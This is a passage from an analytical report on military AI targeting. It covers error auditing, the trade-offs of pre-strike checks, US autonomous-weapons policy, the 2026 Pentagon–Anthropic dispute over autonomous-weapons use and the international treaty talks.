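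Investigating strikes afterward limits how long a false assumption can keep causing harm. If 1% of strikes rest on bad records, investigators have to examine about 300 randomly chosen strikes for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At 340 strikes a day, they would reach that number in about three days if they examined a third of the strikes, but in nearly four weeks if they examined one in 30. Satellite images can show that a building was a school but seldom who was inside, so investigators also need local reports, which take longer to collect in enemy territory.

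### What delay costs

Any check made during a battle gives targets time to leave. In a hypothetical case, software flags 100 vehicles as mobile missile launchers, and 80 of them are. Launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. About 28% of the real launchers would therefore leave during a ten-minute check, because e^(−10/30) is about 0.72. If the check catches 18 of the 20 mistakes, the army hits about 57 launchers and two wrong targets, whereas without the check it would hit 80 launchers and 20 wrong targets.

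The army has avoided 18 wrong strikes but let 23 launchers go. If a wrong strike does harm worth 19B and an escaped launcher does no further harm, the check saves 342B and loses 23B. If each escaped launcher goes on to do harm worth 19B, the loss rises to 460B and the check is no longer worthwhile. Officers who oppose a safeguard and lawyers who support it may therefore agree about the software but disagree about what the launchers will do next.

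Delay can also let the enemy act first. An enemy willing to accept more mistakes could fire within seconds, while a more careful force was still waiting for its second source. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) claims that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a related argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

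This argument is convincing for some mobile targets and for missile defence, where having to get permission for every shot effectively took Patriot out of combat. It is much weaker for fixed targets, since a building that has stood in one place for ten years will still be there after a half-hour check. Acting first also gains nothing if the estimate is wrong, as when Russia fired cruise missiles at wooden decoy launchers. Militaries can do much of the protective work, including testing, training and updating records, before a war, so it takes up no time in battle.

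### What US rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires several of these measures. It calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended; otherwise, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Developers must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for new tests.

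The directive defines failure to include failures caused by decoys, human error and unanticipated situations as well as broken equipment, so the definition covers many miscalculations. The directive calls for an acceptable level of risk, and states that this does not mean never attacking.

Under US Defense Department policy, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people assume it requires one.

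Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, although the testing rules still apply. One exemption covers human-supervised defences of bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, which probably includes systems like Patriot. Another covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed boats by attacking objects. The boats in the hypothetical strait, where a drifting buoy set off a battle, might therefore never have needed senior approval.

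The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers. Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

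In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. No public announcement of a new version had appeared by early December, although the Pentagon could have changed the policy privately. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended conditions. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what would offset the danger if the Pentagon shortened testing.

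A Senate committee approved stricter rules on AI and autonomous weapons in June as part of its draft defence bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central log of failures and near misses. Those provisions resemble CSET's advice on documenting incidents. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

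The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it is unclear whether it covers targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring programs like Maven closer to being covered by the rules for weapons. It would also require more reviews of software that developers update often, so reviewers would need a way to approve small changes quickly.

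### The AI-first strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. It aimed to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. Thirty days is enough time for many software tests, but very little for field trials in several climates against people trying to fool the system.

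The pressure for speed has continued. A memo from 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for choosing a commander, creating robotics careers and consulting Congress, but none for testing.

The January strategy also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides' disagreement over weapons was about who should judge whether a model is reliable enough to use in them.

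Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement in February that the best models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards did not exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make models more reliable. The argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows how its model was built and where it fails, while a customer who has seen only good results may not discover the weaknesses until a battle.

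The Pentagon argued that the government and the law should determine how the military uses a tool it has bought. Officials said they did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but they would not let a supplier set the rules. The June memorandum goes further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a company that answers to shareholders could cause deaths by disabling a commander's software during an attack.

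Anthropic cannot test Claude on every classified mission, and the Pentagon cannot learn everything about how Anthropic trained it. The Pentagon's proposal to cut its own test office weakens its claim to be the better judge. Anthropic's limit applied only to its own model, and the Pentagon turned to competitors. If their models are no more reliable, the limit did not make such weapons any safer. Independent testers with access to both the model and the planned mission could assess the model's reliability better than either side can alone, but someone would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable.

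The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough for such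 weapons.

### International commitments

After President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, the United States and China, the two largest powers in AI, both said they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle rules out handing the launch decision to a machine. States that already keep people in charge give up little military advantage by following it. The principle does not cover software that might warn a leader that an attack is under way or recommend a response, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check compliance.

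The Senate's draft would write a ban on AI launch decisions into American law. It leaves out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone more slowly. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October the diplomat in charge of part of the November conference proposed completing a draft treaty by 2028.

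At the conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

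Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes the same outcome as a failure. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The experts must also work by consensus, which lets the states most interested in these weapons veto any limit they dislike.

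A binding treaty could address the fear that a less careful enemy will act first, because every member would accept the same limits. But this would work only if members could detect cheating, and they can't see whether a rival's drone software is set to require permission before an attack. Rules on where and when armies may use autonomous weapons, or a ban on types built to attack people, might be easier to check from wreckage and video. Either measure would leave decision-support systems largely unregulated, because the treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves.
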